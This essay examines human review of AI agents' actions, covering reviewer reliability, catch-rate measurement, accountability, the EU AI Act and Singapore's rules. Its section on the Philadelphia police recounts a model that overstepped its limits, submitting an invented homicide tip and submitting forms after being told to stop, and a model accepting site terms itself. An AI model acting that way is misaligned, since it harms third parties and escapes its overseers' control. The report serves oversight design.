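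Supporters can reply that some triggers for human review don't depend on the software's estimate of its own confidence. The shop can require approval for any refund above $100 or any payment to a new account. Employees can also review a random sample of the actions that weren't escalated.

Treating missing evidence as "unknown" is sensible too, but it can create a lot of work. Hossain and colleagues' software returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a person would have to review about 170 harmless actions and, on average, half a dangerous one. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate for harmless actions precisely, but sending unknowns to a person looks more useful for keeping legitimate work from being blocked than for catching dangerous actions.

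### When the person is not ready

A reviewer who rarely hears from an agent may have lost track of what it is doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can disengage and eventually lose the skills they need, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

Filtering raises the share of dangerous actions among the requests people see. In the auto mode example, about one flagged action in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. But Yan's results give little support to the idea that this helps people catch more of them. Seven of the ten requests that reached people after a model's screening were overreach, yet these people blocked no more overreach than people who saw every request.

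Better timing may help more. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When software handed over a chat because the question was beyond the AI agent's abilities, workers could generally make up for this, though it took extra time. They were much less effective when they took over after the customer had become upset. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative resolved problems well and partly repaired the customer's mood, but they chose which chats to enter and may have picked the easier ones.

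Still, the results suggest that people need a way to step in without waiting for an approval prompt. Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Interrupting may be a better use of their skill than answering prompts, as long as they are watching the agent.

### What a company would have to measure

An approval rate can't show whether a checkpoint works. Neither can a test of the reviewers alone, because a bad action has to reach them first and has to stay stopped after they refuse it:

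share of bad actions stopped = share that reach a person × share the person refuses × share that stay stopped

If 80% of bad actions reach a person, the person refuses 60% of those, and the agent finds another way to carry out 10% of the refused actions, the checkpoint stops about 43% of bad actions (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). A company that tested only its reviewers would think it stopped 60%.

Each part needs its own test. To find out what reaches a person, the company can run known bad actions through the whole system and audit a random sample of the actions that ran without approval. It can also plant harmless copies of bad actions in reviewers' normal work and count how many the reviewers refuse. Recording how many requests each reviewer had already answered would let the company check whether the catch rate falls as Turan assumes. The trace after each refusal shows whether the agent reached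 the same result another way.

The company also has to count the good actions reviewers refuse and the time work spends waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reporting the catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each type of case, and repeating the test whenever the agent, its tools or its mix of work changes. Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted actions, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

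The most useful comparison for human review is automatic blocking of the same actions. The company could randomly send some flagged actions to a person and block the rest, then have someone who knows the work judge which ones should have run. Reviewers are worth interrupting if they approve a lot of legitimate work and little that is harmful, but blocking would be safer if they mostly approve whatever they see.

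## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

Automatic blocking may stop more bad refunds than a human reviewer would, but a customer who has lost money can't demand an explanation from a blocking rule. Some supporters of human review therefore argue that, even if software catches more errors, somebody must be able to explain a decision, refuse to carry it out and face consequences for carelessness.

A doctor who signs a prescription risks losing their medical licence. That gives the doctor a reason to be careful and the patient someone to hold responsible. Nobody can take a licence away from auto mode, although its judge blocked many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. LLVM's policy applies similar reasoning by treating the contributor as the author of AI-written code.

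This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but not for requiring that person to approve every action. The shop's owner can answer for a refund that nobody reviewed, as they would for a faulty till, provided they can change the agent or switch it off. Individual review matters more when a decision depends on someone's circumstances. For example, a person claiming welfare should be able to put their case to an official who can make an exception.

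### When the reviewer only absorbs the blame

Critics reply that a reviewer without time, knowledge or authority can't exercise responsibility and only takes the blame. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely. Together, those seven called for reviewers who have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information.

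Green concludes from research on judges, police and others that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They often accept bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Requiring their approval then makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame away from whoever chose it.

Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect match by the police department's facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

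The same could happen at the shop without anyone being careless. Suppose the agent proposes 500 refunds a day, 3% of them wrong, and one employee has ten seconds to review each. If the employee refuses 60% of the wrong ones, about the same share as Yan's most successful group, six still go out every day. The employee's approval is on record for each of them, but the name of the manager who allowed only ten seconds per review is not.

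Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions that people use to make decisions, not agents that act. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the studies that planted bad actions in agents' work mostly support the worry that reviewers are unreliable. The claim about blame is less certain, because a law can hold an organisation responsible whether or not an employee clicked "approve".

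Green would put the burden on the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a public agency would have to publish its reasons, including evidence that any planned human review works, and win public approval. A company could do part of this by testing its reviewers with planted mistakes before relying on them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit. The shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

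- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses part of Green's criticism, since an organisation that gives a reviewer no power to refuse would break the rule. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

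The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. A company could therefore make its reviewers aware of the bias, and they might still approve nearly everything. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time per decision.

None of this binds developers of high-risk systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

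### How Singapore's financial regulator assigns responsibility

According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 in which it expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities. A bank also remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that each institution must keep an inventory of its AI uses that lists who is accountable for them. The expectations on the inventory and risk assessments apply from October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and human control apply from October 2028.

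Under this approach, a bank could not escape responsibility by blaming its supplier, as the Detroit police and their suppliers both tried to do by blaming the investigators. The approach does less to protect a junior reviewer, because the bank can still discipline that person.

In July 2026, MAS published a framework specifically for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers what an agent may do, how software assesses a proposed action before it runs, and what records the institution keeps. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* gives the example of agents that carry out routine payments within preset limits. Whoever set the limits would answer for such a payment, since nobody approves the payment itself. But Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.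 MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

Reviewing every action for accountability is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, but he thinks the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls, which seems a fair minimum.

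### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the form for tips.

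The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. Anthropic reads the transcript as the model producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

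The main check was a set of written instructions. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Ruling them out might not have been enough. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

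In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also describes a classifier that can block a tool call, end the task and alert a person. It looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. Even if it was running in July, it probably would not have blocked the tip, because this task was meant to run on live websites.

The police department's handling of tips limited the harm. The tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why, so it is hard to tell whether a more convincing false tip would also have been stopped.

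Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had the transcript all along but had to find it among a vast number of others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the search, which looked for more serious break-ins. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of logs, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that the review also expanded from cybersecurity tests to other tests that use live websites.

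Anthropic stopped the test process when it found the tip. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, and begun to fix or remove training environments that encourage models to get around restrictions. New blocking measures stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but this necessary test was weak because Anthropic already knew those cases. The report announced no changes to web access in Anthropic's customer products.

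The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials also responded, saying on the day of publication that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models.

The police criticized Anthropic for the false tip, and nobody tried to blame a junior employee, as the chief and the companies had in Detroit. The test ran automatically, with no reviewer between Anthropic and the police. If a contractor had been approving forms every few seconds, the contractor might well have taken some of the blame, even though the instructions and the choice of live websites would have been the same.

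### Records that make responsibility traceable

To work out who is responsible for a bad refund, an investigator needs to know who authorised it, which check passed it and what the software then did.

| What the record should show | For the refund of order 1042 | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised what | The employee's exact words, and the limit on refunds with the name of the manager who set it | Whether the agent overreached or followed a bad instruction |
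| Which check passed it | The version of the rule or model judge, the facts it received and its verdict; the name of any human reviewer | Whether the check failed or never ran |
| What the software executed | The exact order number and amount, and the payment system's confirmation | Whether the agent's own report is true |

The software around the agent should write these records, and the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent that invents a return number in its report to a customer could also invent one in a log.

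The company also has to keep the records long enough. Once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the false tip, but one of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated took place in January 2026 and was discovered only after Anthropic found the missing logs in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence.

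### Proof of approval and proof of understanding

Suppose the log for a $400 refund on a $40 kettle contains the line "approved by J. Smith, 14:02". That line shows that somebody using Smith's account clicked a button. Smith had no way of seeing the error if the screen showed only "Refund order 1042?", but has more to explain if it showed both amounts side by side.

A record can show consent that no person gave. In one case @IT describes, Claude Mythos 5 reached a website that required visitors to accept its terms for using data, and the model accepted them itself. The site's records would presumably look the same as if a researcher had read the terms and agreed.

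Evidence that an approval was informed would include a copy of what the reviewer saw, a list of any documents they opened, and the time they took. A reviewer who decided in two seconds can't have read a ten-page trace, but taking ten minutes is weaker evidence that they did read it, because they may have been doing something else. The record should also show whether the reviewer had the authority to refuse and what happened to reviewers who refused, since someone who expects trouble for delaying work isn't free to say no.

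Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This test works poorly when the agent is good, because even a perfect reviewer would approve most of its work. The share of planted mistakes a reviewer catches is better evidence, but it measures the reviewer's usual attention, not their understanding of a particular refund.

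For the most serious decisions, the reviewer could write down a provisional answer before seeing the agent's proposal. Green cites research in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. Unlike a click on "approve", it would also leave a record of the reviewer's own judgement.

### What remains undecided

It is unclear how much human oversight Article 14 will require from companies that run agents. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, but apart from the rule on biometric matches, it doesn't require them to approve each decision. A company could argue that a model judge, a stop button and a daily sample are enough. Regulators and courts have yet to test that argument, and the first duties for high-risk systems don't take effect for another year.

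The division of blame between companies is no clearer. If an employee types "make this right for her", a model judge from one company approves two refunds, and a payment tool from another issues them, each party can point to someone else's mistake. In a report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) spread responsibility for managing agents' risks across developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects, and argue that none of these can ensure that agents are reliable on its own. That is realistic about prevention, but a customer who is owed money needs to know whom to ask. MAS holds banks accountable whoever built the software, so their customers can go to the bank.

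People outside these companies also need a way to tell when an agent has contacted them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that a model had written it. Bengio and colleagues list traceable identity among their ten principles for managing agents, and recommend research on identifying agents so that others can trace their actions. But police who accept anonymous tips through a form can't require agents to identify themselves without also requiring it of witnesses, some of whom would then stay silent.
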